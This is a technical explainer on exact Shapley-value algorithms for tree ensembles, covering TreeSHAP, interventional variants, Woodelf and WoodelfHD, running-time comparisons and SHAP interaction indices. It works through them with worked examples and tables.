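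### A feature that appears twice on a path

Numerical features often appear several times on one path. A path might test whether a patient is over 50 and, further down, whether the patient is over 60. A coalition either includes age or doesn't, so the two tests must count as one player. Otherwise the calculation would include coalitions in which age is known at one split and hidden at the other.

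When the algorithm meets a feature already in the list, it removes the earlier entry with UNWIND, multiplies the old factors by the new ones, and uses EXTEND to add the feature again with the products. If 60 per cent of the cover passes the first test and half of the rows that reach the second test pass it, the combined hidden factor is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The combined known factor is 1 for a patient aged 65, who passes both tests, and 0 for one aged 55, who passes only the first.

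Mitchell and colleagues describe the same step geometrically. All of a path's tests on one feature together define a single range of values with a lower and an upper bound. Their GPU version merges repeated tests into such ranges before computing any SHAP values, so it doesn't need UNWIND for this purpose.

### Running time and memory

*Explainable AI for Trees* proves the running time by counting the work at each node. The list never has more than $D+1$ numbers, so one call to EXTEND or UNWIND takes $O(D)$ steps. An internal node needs one EXTEND, a search for an earlier entry of the same feature and possibly one UNWIND, so it also takes $O(D)$ steps. A leaf needs one UNWIND for each of up to $D$ features, which takes $O(D^2)$ steps.

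A binary tree with $L$ leaves has $L-1$ internal nodes. The internal nodes therefore take $O(LD)$ steps in total and the leaves $O(LD^2)$. The leaves dominate, and for $T$ trees the total is

$$O(TLD^2).$$

If the trees are balanced, $D$ is about $\log_2 L$ and the bound becomes $O(TL\log^2 L)$. The running time is polynomial in the size of the trees, but a tree of depth $D$ can have as many as $2^D$ leaves, so deep trees can still be slow to explain. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) removed one of the two factors of $D$ from the bound.

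The algorithm needs $O(D^2+M)$ memory. At each leaf, it has to keep only the lists for the nodes on the current path, which are at most $D+1$ lists with at most $D+1$ entries each. The final SHAP values take another $M$ numbers. The algorithm can process the trees one after another in the same space.

Computing Shapley values is NP-hard for arbitrary games, but it takes polynomial time here because the path-dependent game is a sum of $L$ products for each tree, each with at most $D$ features.

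*Explainable AI for Trees* used three gradient-boosted models of medical data. One predicted the risk of death for 14,407 participants in a US health survey from the 1970s. Another predicted whether patients with chronic kidney disease would reach end-stage disease within four years, and the third predicted how long hospital procedures would take. The last column of this table gives $TLD^2$, assuming every tree is full, with $2^D$ leaves.

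| Model | Trees | Maximum depth | Features | Basic steps per prediction, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 6,765 | 4 | 79 | 1.7 million |
| Kidney disease | 2,300 | 5 | 333 | 1.8 million |
| Procedure duration | 530 | 10 | 2,185 | 54 million |

For the mortality model, the brute-force method would have to go through the trees for each of $2^{79}$ (about $6\times10^{23}$) coalitions. The values in the last column don't depend on the number of features. The procedure model requires the most computation because its trees are deep, even though it has far fewer of them. The figures leave out the constant factor, so they indicate scale rather than exact operation counts.

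Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that explaining a prediction from an XGBoost model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10 took 0.08 seconds. That speed made it practical to explain every row of a dataset instead of a few selected cases.

### Comparison with sampling methods

Before TreeSHAP, people had to estimate Shapley values for large tree ensembles by sampling. *Explainable AI for Trees* compared TreeSHAP with KernelSHAP and with IME, a sampling method by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko that can give more samples to the features whose contributions vary most. KernelSHAP and IME work with any model because they use only its inputs and outputs. But they have to run the whole ensemble for every sample, and their estimates vary from one run to the next.

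In the first experiment, Lundberg's team trained an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees on each of several simulated datasets with increasing numbers of features. They ran every method ten times and measured how much the results varied. KernelSHAP and IME needed proportionally more samples as features increased to keep the variation constant. TreeSHAP's running time barely changed, and its results did not vary between runs.

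The second experiment used the kidney data, which had 333 features and covered 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients. The team counted an estimate as low-variance if its standard deviation over repeated runs was less than 1 per cent of the tenth-largest feature effect. Explaining the dataset to this standard by sampling would have taken 1.8 days of processor time, or about 14 seconds per visit if that total includes every visit.

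For SHAP interaction values, which divide a prediction among pairs of features, the estimate was 3.3 years of processor time. The method repeats the ordinary calculation twice for each of the 333 features, once with the feature known and once with it hidden, so it should take about 666 times the ordinary 1.8 days, or roughly 3.3 years.

These figures favour the sampling methods. They include only the time spent running the model, not the methods' own calculations, and hidden features were filled in from a single background row, whereas a realistic application would average over many. But the required precision was strict, and a user who wants one explanation may accept a noisier answer. According to the paper, sampling is often practical for individual explanations but becomes impractical for whole datasets.

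The experiment also leaves the path-dependent values untested. To measure the errors of KernelSHAP and IME, the team needed the correct values for the game those methods were estimating. It computed them with interventional TreeSHAP, using the average of the data as the only background row. The comparison therefore shows how much computation it takes to remove sampling noise, whichever game one chooses.

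### What the algorithm computes exactly

TreeSHAP computes the exact Shapley values of the path-dependent game, matching the brute-force method apart from rounding. Local accuracy and consistency therefore hold exactly for that game. Because there is no sampling error, the user doesn't need to check whether an estimate has converged.

However, the values $v(S)$ that define the game are themselves approximations. In the 2018 and 2019 papers, the title of the recursive procedure that follows the branches describes it as an estimate of the conditional expectation. In the journal version, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues present the same procedure as an estimate of the interventional expectation. They state that the path-dependent algorithm only approximates this expectation, but that its Shapley values are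 exact for the $v(S)$ that the procedure defines.

In the running example, the procedure does not consistently match either the conditional or the interventional expectation. When only B is known, it gives 50, but the conditional value is 80. When only A is known, it gives 80, but the interventional value is 50 because half of all training rows have B = 1. The results of 45 and 15 are therefore exact only for the path-dependent game, and more computing power would not turn them into the values of another game.

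## 2019–2026: explaining a prediction against background data

The interventional game fills in hidden features from background rows. Unlike the path-dependent game's values, its values do not change with the order of a tree's splits. Lundberg's team published an exact algorithm for it in *Explainable AI for Trees*. They called the algorithm Independent Tree SHAP because it treats the known features as independent of the hidden ones, but most people now call it interventional TreeSHAP. The paper gave pseudocode but no detailed proof. Laberge and Pequignot supplied one in 2022.

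### One row against another

The interventional game with $R$ background rows is the average of $R$ games, each with a single background row. Because Shapley values are linear in the game, we can explain the row $x$ against each background row $z$ separately and average the results. In each of these games, $v(S)$ is the model's output for a hybrid row that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $z$. The SHAP values divide the difference $f(x)-f(z)$ among the features. Laberge and Pequignot note that this suits contrastive questions, such as why a model gives one person a higher risk of stroke than another.

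A hybrid is a complete row, so it reaches exactly one leaf of each tree. For a given leaf, we therefore only need to know which hybrids reach it. Each feature on the path to the leaf falls into one of four cases:

| $x$ meets the path's conditions on the feature | $z$ meets them | Value a hybrid needs to reach the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either |
| Yes | No | The one from $x$ |
| No | Yes | The one from $z$ |
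| No | No | None: no hybrid reaches the leaf |

If any feature is in the last case, the leaf contributes nothing. Otherwise, let $V$ be the number of features on the path that need the value from one particular row and, of these, let $U$ be the number that need it from $x$. All other features are dummies. Among the $V$ features, the only coalition that reaches the leaf contains all $U$ features and none of the others.

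A feature that needs the value from $x$ makes a difference only if it arrives after the other $U-1$ features of its kind and before all $V-U$ features that need the value from $z$. The leaf's contribution then rises from 0 to the leaf's output $w_\ell$. A feature that needs the value from $z$ makes a difference only if it is the first of its kind to arrive and all $U$ others are already there, in which case the contribution falls from $w_\ell$ to 0. The Shapley formula thus has a single nonzero term for each feature:

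$$\phi_i^{\ell}=\begin{cases}\;\;\,w_\ell\,\dfrac{(U-1)!\,(V-U)!}{V!} & \text{if } i \text{ needs the value from } x,\\[2ex]-\,w_\ell\,\dfrac{U!\,(V-U-1)!}{V!} & \text{if } i \text{ needs the value from } z.\end{cases}$$

With $U=2$ and $V=3$, for example, the two features that must take their values from $x$ each receive $w_\ell/6$, and the remaining feature receives $-w_\ell/3$. These credits sum to zero because neither $x$ nor $z$ reaches the leaf, although one of their hybrids does. If $x$ reaches the leaf and $z$ does not, $U=V$ and the credits sum to $w_\ell$.

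### One pass through the tree

The algorithm starts at the root and compares the two rows at every split it reaches. If both rows go the same way, it follows only that branch. If they go different ways on a feature that has not separated them earlier on the path, it follows both branches and records that the feature must come from $x$ on one and from $z$ on the other. If the same feature separates them again further down, the algorithm follows only the row already recorded for that feature, since a hybrid cannot take one feature from both rows. It therefore visits only leaves that some hybrid can reach.

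At a leaf, all the features that must take their value from $x$ receive the same credit, and so do all those that must take it from $z$. Each leaf can therefore return two numbers, which the algorithm adds up on its way back to the root. At the split where feature $i$ first separates the rows, $i$ receives the sum of the positive credits from the branch that $x$ takes and the sum of the negative credits from the branch that $z$ takes.

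This requires a constant amount of work at each node, so one background row takes $O(L)$ steps per tree and the whole explanation takes

$$O(TRL).$$

The path-dependent algorithm takes $O(TLD^2)$ time, and the interventional bound replaces $D^2$ with $R$, the number of background rows. Lundberg's team used 200 background rows in their experiments. With that many rows and trees of depth 6, where $D^2$ is 36, the interventional bound is about five and a half times as large as the path-dependent one.

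### The running example

To explain the row (1,1), we again need only the leaf with output 100. The row meets both conditions on the path, so wherever the background row has a 0, we must use the value from (1,1) to reach the leaf. If the background row is (0,0), we need both values from (1,1), so each feature receives 50. If it is (1,0), the rows differ only in B, so B receives all 100.

| Background row | Share of the data | Credit to A | Credit to B |
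|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 40% | 50 | 50 |
| (1,0) | 10% | 0 | 100 |
| (0,1) | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 30 | 30 |

The average credits still add up to 60, but A and B now receive 30 each instead of 45 and 15. A tree that split on B first would give the same result, because the hybrids' outputs depend on the function the tree computes, not on how the tree is built. The conditional game also gives 30 each, but only because this example is symmetric.

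Explaining the row (1,0) produces negative credits. Against the background row (0,1), both outputs are 0, but the hybrid that takes A from the explained row and B from the background row is (1,1), with an output of 100. A therefore receives 50 and B receives −50. Against (1,1), B receives −100, and the other two background rows contribute nothing. The averages are 5 for A and −45 for B, compared with 20 and −60 in the path-dependent game.

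### Explaining a model's loss

Lundberg's team developed the algorithm partly to explain a model's loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The SHAP values of the loss show which features made a prediction better or worse, and the team used them to monitor a hospital model over time.

The path-dependent game cannot provide these values because it gives only an average output for each coalition, and the loss computed from an average output can differ from the average loss. Suppose the true outcome is 50 and the model outputs 0 for half of the background rows and 100 for the other half. The average output of 50 has a squared error of 0, but the average squared error is 2,500. Comparing $x$ with one background row at a time solves this problem because each hybrid has a single output, from which its loss can be computed.

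Another difficulty remains. The loss depends on the ensemble's total output, so it is not a sum of losses for the separate trees, and linearity no longer allows us to explain each tree on its own. *Explainable AI for Trees* deals with this by composition, an approximation that Lundberg and Lee had proposed for neural networks under the name Deep SHAP. The method divides $f(x)-f(z)$ exactly among the features and then multiplies every share by

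$$\frac{g(f(x))-g(f(z))}{f(x)-f(z)},$$

where $g$ is the loss as a function of the model's output, given the true outcome for $x$. The rescaled shares add up to the difference in loss, and the method averages them over the background rows. The same approach works for other nonlinear transformations, such as the one from log-odds to probability.

The two-tree version of the running example, in which the second tree adds 10 if B = 1, shows how the approximation can go wrong. Take (1,1) as the row to explain, (0,0) as the only background row and 110 as the true outcome:

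| Features taken from (1,1) | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12,100 |
| A | 0 | 12,100 |
| B | 10 | 10,000 |
| A and B | 110 | 0 |

The SHAP values of the output are 50 for A and 60 for B. The error falls by 12,100 while the output rises by 110, so the factor is −110. Multiplying the SHAP values by this factor gives approximate values for the loss of −5,500 and −6,600. Applying the Shapley formula directly to the last column gives −5,000 and −7,100. Both pairs sum to −12,100, but the approximation gives A too much credit for reducing the error and B too little.

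### How many background rows are enough

Interventional TreeSHAP is exact for the background rows it receives, but using only a sample of the data as background brings back sampling error. In the running example, A's credit against a single background row is 0, 50 or 100, with a standard deviation of about 33. With 100 randomly chosen background rows, A's SHAP value would typically miss the correct 30 by about 3.3 points, and with 1,000 rows by about 1. Checking local accuracy doesn't detect this error, because the values still add up to the prediction minus the average output for the sample.

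*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) reports that the SHAP package uses at most 100 background rows, even if the user supplies a larger dataset. Lundberg's team used 200.

How much accuracy is lost by sampling the background data varies between datasets. In *Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees*, Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) compared SHAP values computed from samples with those computed from the whole background dataset. They measured agreement by $R^2$, which is 1 if the values match perfectly. With samples of 100 rows, the average $R^2$ over ten runs was 0.98 on one dataset, 0.95 on another and 0.79 on a third, where the worst run scored 0.69. With 1,000 rows, all three averages were at least 0.98. The models had a linear function at each leaf instead of a constant, so the size of the error may differ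 for ordinary trees.

### Grouping the background rows

The original algorithm repeats its work for every pair of an explained row and a background row, so explaining $K$ rows takes $O(KRTL)$ time. Explaining a million rows against a million background rows would require a trillion passes through each tree.

Zern and colleagues removed the product of $K$ and $R$ with a method called PLTreeSHAP. Many background rows meet exactly the same conditions on the path to a leaf, so they lead to the same credits. PLTreeSHAP counts these rows in advance and does the calculation once for each group. The table for the running example is grouped this way, so it needs four calculations instead of 100.

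To form the groups, PLTreeSHAP sends every background row down both branches of every split and records whether the row itself would have taken each branch. A leaf at depth $D$ can have up to $2^D$ such patterns. For each row to explain, the algorithm then goes through the tree together with these counts. At each split it has up to three cases to follow: both the explained row and the group take a branch, only the explained row does, or only the group does. If neither does, no hybrid can take that branch. The three cases multiply at every level, so the total time is

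$$O(RTL+KT\,3^D D).$$

In one test, Zern and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a model with 500 trees of depth 4. The existing interventional TreeSHAP took 8.4 seconds with 1,000 background rows. PLTreeSHAP used about 6,100 rows and took 0.38 seconds to group them and 0.09 seconds to compute the explanations. Part of the speedup came from a faster implementation, since the team's own version without grouping took 4.8 seconds.

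Grouping is less likely to save time when the background dataset is very large and there are few predictions to explain. On a dataset with about 387,000 background rows, PLTreeSHAP took 207 seconds to prepare and another 7.6 seconds to explain 100 predictions. The existing algorithm explained them in 20 seconds using a sample of 1,000 background rows. PLTreeSHAP has to do the preparation only once, so at these rates its total time would be lower after roughly 1,700 predictions. Path-dependent TreeSHAP took 0.13 seconds, but it computes the values of a different game.

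### Paths as Boolean formulas

PLTreeSHAP still does up to $3^D$ calculations per tree for every row it explains. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, Woodelf, moves this work into the preparation as well. For each pair of explained and background rows, it represents each leaf by a Boolean formula that is true for exactly the coalitions that reach the leaf. A feature appears unnegated if reaching the leaf requires the explained row's value, negated if it requires the background row's value, and not at all if either value will do.

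The leaf with output 100 has the formula "A and B" when the row (1,1) is compared with (0,0), and "A and not B" when (1,0) is compared with (0,1). The Shapley values of such a formula are the leaf credits that Laberge and Pequignot derived, in a different form.

For each leaf, Woodelf calculates the credits for every pair of patterns, one for the explained row and one for the background row. It multiplies these credits by the share of background rows with each pattern and adds up the results, which gives a table with one total for each pattern of the explained row. To explain a prediction, the algorithm only has to look up the entry for the row's pattern at each leaf and sum them.

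The same procedure can compute path-dependent values. The only change is that the shares come from the covers instead of from background rows, by multiplying the shares of the cover that follow or leave the path at each split. For A's credit in the explanation of (1,1), the calculation is:

| Conditions the background row meets | Formula | Credit to A | Share in the data | Share from the covers |
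|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 and B = 1 | Always true | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| A = 1 only | B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| B = 1 only | A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Neither | A and B | 50 | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Weighted average | | | 30 | 45 |

The last row shows both of A's earlier values. They differ because only 10 per cent of the real rows have A = 0 and B = 1, while the covers imply 40 per cent. The covers count B only among rows with A = 1.

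Woodelf relies only on linearity, so it can also compute other linear measures, such as the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight and therefore does not generally satisfy local accuracy. *Woodelf++* (2026) extends the method to partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output as one or two features change. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) takes a separate approach to computing partial dependence.

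Nadel and Wettenstein tested Woodelf on models with 100 trees of depth 6. Their larger dataset, of network connections, had about 3 million rows to explain and 4.9 million background rows. Woodelf took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU, while PLTreeSHAP took 44 minutes. PLTreeSHAP did not support XGBoost, so it ran on a comparable LightGBM model. The SHAP package would have needed an estimated eight years with all the background rows and about 90 minutes with 100 of them. In a separate check of 1,000 rows, Woodelf's values matched the SHAP package's to within 0.00001.

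### Deep trees

Both PLTreeSHAP and Woodelf become slow for deep trees because $3^D$ grows from 729 at depth 6 to more than 14 million at depth 15. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) puts the practical limit at a depth of about 12. Many models exceed that depth. LightGBM sets no maximum depth by default, and Philipp Probst and colleagues, cited in *WOODELF-HD*, found an optimal maximum depth of around 13 for XGBoost across 38 datasets.

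The new version, WoodelfHD, replaces $3^D$ with $2^D D$ by using a regularity in the table of credits. For any feature A on the path, the table can be divided into four quarters according to whether the explained row and the background row meet the condition on A. The quarter where neither does is all zeros. If $P$ is the quarter where only the explained row meets the condition and $Q$ is the quarter where only the background row does, then the quarter where both do equals $P+Q$. This is because a formula that requires A and an otherwise identical one that excludes A together cover the same coalitions as one that does not mention A.

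Now let $g_0$ and $g_1$ hold the shares of background rows that fail and meet the condition. The totals are

$$Qg_1\quad\text{and}\quad Pg_0+(P+Q)g_1=P(g_0+g_1)+Qg_1$$

for explained rows that fail and meet it respectively. The algorithm therefore needs two multiplications of half the size instead of three, and it repeats the trick for every feature on the path. At depth 15, this reduces 14 million steps to about 490,000. WoodelfHD also saves memory by handling one leaf at a time and merging repeated tests of a feature, as Mitchell and colleagues had done on graphics processors.

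| Method | Steps to explain $K$ rows against $R$ background rows |
|---|---|
| Interventional TreeSHAP | $KRTL$ |
| PLTreeSHAP | $RTL+KT\,3^D D$ |
| Woodelf | $RTL+KTLD+TL\,3^D D$ |
| WoodelfHD | $RTL+KTLD+TL\,2^D D^2$ |

Wettenstein and colleagues compared the programs on a fraud-detection dataset with 118,108 rows to explain and 472,432 background rows. They used LightGBM models with 100 trees and a computer with 50 GB of memory. The times in this table are for an ordinary processor:

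| Depth | SHAP package (estimated) | PLTreeSHAP | Woodelf | WoodelfHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days | 186 seconds | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 9 | 61 days | 39 minutes | 84 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 12 | 97 days | 3.8 hours | 58 minutes | 104 seconds |
| 15 | 134 days | 12.8 hours (estimated) | 36 hours (estimated) | 285 seconds |
| 18 | 173 days | Out of memory | Out of memory | 24 minutes |
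| 21 | 209 days | Out of memory | Out of memory | 3 hours |

On a graphics processor, WoodelfHD took 12 minutes at depth 21. Its running time still grows exponentially with depth. The original algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the trees, but it grows with the product of the number of explained rows and the number of background rows. Nobody has found an exact algorithm that avoids both problems or proved that none exists.

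## 2018–2026: interactions within a single prediction

A feature's SHAP value combines its own contribution with those it makes jointly with other features. In the mortality model from *Explainable AI for Trees*, a systolic blood pressure of 180 mmHg has a SHAP value of about 0.2 for some people and 0.6 for others. The model's output is the logarithm of a relative death rate, so the same reading multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.2 for the first group and 1.8 for the second. Other features must account for the difference, but the SHAP value of blood pressure doesn't show which ones. In 2018, Lundberg, Erion and Lee proposed SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from the effects it shares with each of the other features.

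### The joint effect of two features

Two features interact if the contribution of one depends on whether the other is known. For a coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, their joint effect is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

This is the contribution of $i$ when $j$ is known, minus the contribution of $i$ when $j$ is hidden. Swapping $i$ and $j$ gives the same number. For the row (1,1) of the running example in the path-dependent game, A contributes 50 when B is known and 40 when B is hidden, so the joint effect is 10.

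With more than two features, the joint effect can vary with $S$, and the Shapley interaction index averages it:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

The weights come from random orders of arrival, as in the Shapley value, except that $i$ and $j$ arrive together as a single player. According to *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019), Guillermo Owen proposed the index for pairs in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999.

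Grabisch and Roubens proved that only this index satisfies versions of linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, agrees with the Shapley value for single players, and satisfies a recursive axiom. For a pair $i$, $j$, the recursive axiom requires the score to equal the Shapley value of $i$ in a game where $j$ is always present, minus its Shapley value when $j$ is always absent.

### The SHAP interaction matrix

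The ordinary SHAP values already add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Listing the joint effects next to them would therefore count part of the prediction twice. SHAP interaction values avoid this by arranging the credit in a matrix with one row and one column per feature. Each pair's joint effect goes in two equal halves into the two cells where the features meet, and the diagonal holds the main effect, which is whatever remains of the feature's SHAP value:

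$$\Phi_{ij}=\Phi_{ji}=\tfrac12 I_{ij},\qquad \Phi_{ii}=\phi_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\Phi_{ij}.$$

Every row then sums to the feature's SHAP value, and the whole matrix sums to the prediction minus the average. For the row (1,1) in the path-dependent game, the matrix is:

| | A | B | Sum (SHAP value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 15 |

TreeSHAP computes the matrix by applying the recursive axiom directly. For each feature $j$, it explains the prediction once with $j$ forced present and once with $j$ forced absent. Each run produces values for all the other features, and half the difference between the two runs' values gives the column for $j$.

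In the running example, only the leaf with output 100 matters. When B is present, its factor on the path is 1, and A receives 100 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 50. When B is absent, its factor is 0.8, and A receives 40. Half the difference is 5, as in the table. Repeating this for all $M$ features takes $O(TMLD^2)$ time, $M$ times the bound for ordinary SHAP values.

Many cells of the matrix are zero in practice. A leaf's contribution to the path-dependent game depends only on the features on its path, so two features can interact only if some path tests both. An ensemble of single-split trees therefore has no interactions. These restrictions also hold in the interventional game, but not in the conditional one.

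### Why the sign depends on the game

The three games give different joint effects for the row (1,1):

| Game | $v(\{A\})$ | $v(\{B\})$ | Joint effect | Main effect of A | Main effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 80 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Interventional | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Conditional | 80 | 80 | −20 | 40 | 40 |

In each row, the joint effect and the two main effects add up to 60. The interventional game replaces a hidden feature independently of the known one, so its joint effect reflects how the model combines the two values. The output is 100 only if both are 1, so knowing one increases the other's contribution. A contributes 10 by itself and 50 once B is known.

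In the conditional game, a known feature also carries information about the hidden one. Learning that A = 1 raises the probability that B = 1 to 80 per cent, which brings the expected output to 80. B then adds only 20, instead of the 40 it would have added if it had come first. The joint effect becomes negative because the overlap in information outweighs the AND in the model.

The path-dependent game reflects the correlation when A is known but not when B is, because the tree splits on A first. Its result of 10 lies between the other two. A tree that split on B first would also give 10, but with the main effects of A and B swapped.

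If A and B were independent and each equal to 1 in half of the rows, all three games would give a joint effect of 25, so the disagreement comes entirely from the correlation. If each feature still equals 1 in half of the rows, the conditional joint effect falls to zero when two-thirds of the rows with A = 1 also have B = 1, and it is negative above that share.

The conditional game can even produce an interaction with a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the model outputs 100 if A = 1 and 0 otherwise, and the data are unchanged. Knowing B = 1 raises the expected output from 50 to 80, but B adds nothing once A is known, so their joint effect is −30. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes the general point for the Shapley-Taylor index, an alternative to the Shapley interaction index. In the interventional game, the Shapley-Taylor index gives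 no credit to features that the model doesn't use, but in the conditional game it can.

### Interactions in two medical models

*Explainable AI for Trees* used SHAP interaction values to look for patterns across all the people in its medical datasets. In the mortality model, the interaction between age and sex showed that the difference in predicted risk between men and women changes with age and is largest at 60. The SHAP values for sex don't show this pattern clearly, because being male always raises the predicted risk. Lundberg's team thought deaths from heart disease among men near that age were a plausible cause.

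The team also split the SHAP value of blood pressure into the part due to its interaction with age and the remainder. Age accounted for most of the variation in this SHAP value among people with the same blood pressure. High blood pressure raises the model's predicted risk more when it appears early in life.

In the kidney model, a high white blood cell count increased the predicted risk more when the patient also had high blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A high count is a common marker of inflammation, and earlier research had suggested that inflammation speeds up the loss of kidney function. The team took the interaction as support for that idea.

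These results describe what the models learned, and the medical explanations are hypotheses. Correlation between features further complicates interpretation. In the running example, it reduces the path-dependent joint effect from 25 to 10, even though the model's function stays the same. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so part of their interaction may reflect this correlation rather than how the model combines them.

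### Rival ways to share the credit

The four standard axioms determine a unique division of credit among single features, but not when groups of features can also receive credit. Each interaction index therefore adds a further requirement. Much of the difference between the indices is in how they treat interactions among more features than the explanation covers. If an explanation lists only single features and pairs, for example, the effect of a group of four has to be assigned to those terms.

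Shapley interaction index scores don't add up to the prediction minus the average once pairs are included. In 2023, Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg proposed n-Shapley values, also called k-SII, which correct this by adjusting the scores of smaller groups. For pairs, the correction gives the same division as the SHAP interaction matrix.

Dhamdhere and colleagues required the scores to add up from the start. In their Shapley-Taylor index, a group below the maximum size receives only the effect it has when all other features are hidden. For a single feature, this is $v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)$. Groups of the maximum size share the remainder. "Taylor" refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point and puts the rest into a remainder term.

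Shapley values solve a regression in which their sums best approximate $v(S)$ over all coalitions, with particular weights and an exact fit for the empty and full coalitions. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) adds terms for pairs or larger groups to this regression. Tsai and colleagues proved that Faith-Shap is the only index of this best-fit kind that satisfies all four standard axioms.

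For a game that pays 100 if all four of its features are known and nothing otherwise, the indices give these scores:

| Index | Each of 4 features | Each of 6 pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 25 | 33.3 | 300 |
| k-SII | −25 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Faith-Shap | −20 | 30 | 100 |

No feature in this game lowers the payoff, yet k-SII and Faith-Shap give each one a negative score to offset the large scores of the pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues objected to such negative scores, using a model in which three features add 1 each and a further $c$ if all three are present. The SHAP interaction matrix gives each feature a main effect of $1-c/6$, which is negative when $c$ is greater than 6. (The paper prints $1-c/3$, but its formula gives $1-c/6$.) Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair $c/3$. Faith-Shap produces the same numbers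 as the matrix for this model, so the objection applies to it as well.

They also showed that features can interact even when their interaction score is zero. For example, suppose a game has a value of 1 if at least two of three features are known, and 0 otherwise. When the third feature is hidden, the other two raise the value only if both are known, so their joint effect is +1. When the third is known, either of the others is enough, so their joint effect is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these effects to zero for every pair, whereas Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3.

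Tsai and colleagues responded with an example that counts against Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because its members cooperate poorly. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody achieves anything alone, and each pair +0.1, although working in pairs reduces the payoff. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 that define the game. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair exactly 0.

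Each paper uses games that suit its own index. Shapley-Taylor is suited to measuring what a feature does when nothing else is known, while Faith-Shap is better when the scores should approximate the output for many coalitions. The choice of index makes no difference when the game has no interactions above the maximum size. For example, in the path-dependent and interventional games, all the indices that add up correctly give the same main effects and pair effects for an ensemble of depth-two trees.

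### Interactions of any size

In 2024, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, introduced TreeSHAP-IQ, an exact algorithm for interactions among any number of features. Like TreeSHAP, it works leaf by leaf. Suppose that the path to leaf $\ell$ tests a set $P$ of $d$ features, and let $G$ be a group of $s$ of them. With the known factors $k_j$ and hidden factors $h_j$ used for TreeSHAP, the leaf contributes

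$$I_G^{\ell}=w_\ell\prod_{j\in G}(k_j-h_j)\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus G}\frac{|S|!\,(d-s-|S|)!}{(d-s+1)!}\prod_{j\in S}k_j\prod_{j\in P\setminus(S\cup G)}h_j .$$

If $G$ is a single feature, this is the formula for an ordinary SHAP value. For the pair A and B in the running example, no other features remain on the path, and the leaf contributes 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10.

The sum again depends only on the total weight of the coalitions of each size. Following *Linear TreeShap*, TreeSHAP-IQ stores these totals as a polynomial with one factor for each feature on the path. It adds a feature by multiplying by its factor and removes one by dividing by it. It also keeps two small polynomials for each group, one that gives the product of the differences $k_j-h_j$ and one that contains the factors to divide out. It can update all of these polynomials in a single pass through the tree.

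The difficulty is the number of groups. Twenty features form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 77,520 groups of seven. At each split, the algorithm may have to update every group that contains the feature being tested, so explaining one row takes

$$O\!\left(TLD\binom{M-1}{s-1}\right)$$

time. For pairs, this saves a factor of about $D$ compared with running the original TreeSHAP twice per feature. On a credit dataset with 20 features, TreeSHAP-IQ was about 10,000 times faster than a naive calculation, but on housing data with eight features it was no faster.

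The larger groups sometimes changed the explanation considerably. For one house in California, the ordinary SHAP values gave latitude a positive contribution. Once pairs were included, most of this contribution moved to the interaction between latitude and longitude, which together identify the exact location. For one applicant in the credit data, the loan amount mattered mainly in combination with other features. Its interaction with the instalment rate raised the output, and its interaction with the loan's duration lowered it.

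Muschalik and colleagues also computed interactions of up to seven features for one applicant. The effects were small by size five and almost disappeared at sizes six and seven. This result comes from a single prediction, so it doesn't establish what maximum interaction size is safe to use for other models. The team did not test whether seeing larger interactions helps people understand a prediction better, and recommended user studies.

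TreeSHAP-IQ can compute other indices by changing the weights on coalitions of each size. This works for Shapley-Taylor, but for Faith-Shap the necessary weights were known only for groups of the maximum size. The algorithm uses the path-dependent game but can also use the interventional game, with computation that grows with the number of background rows.

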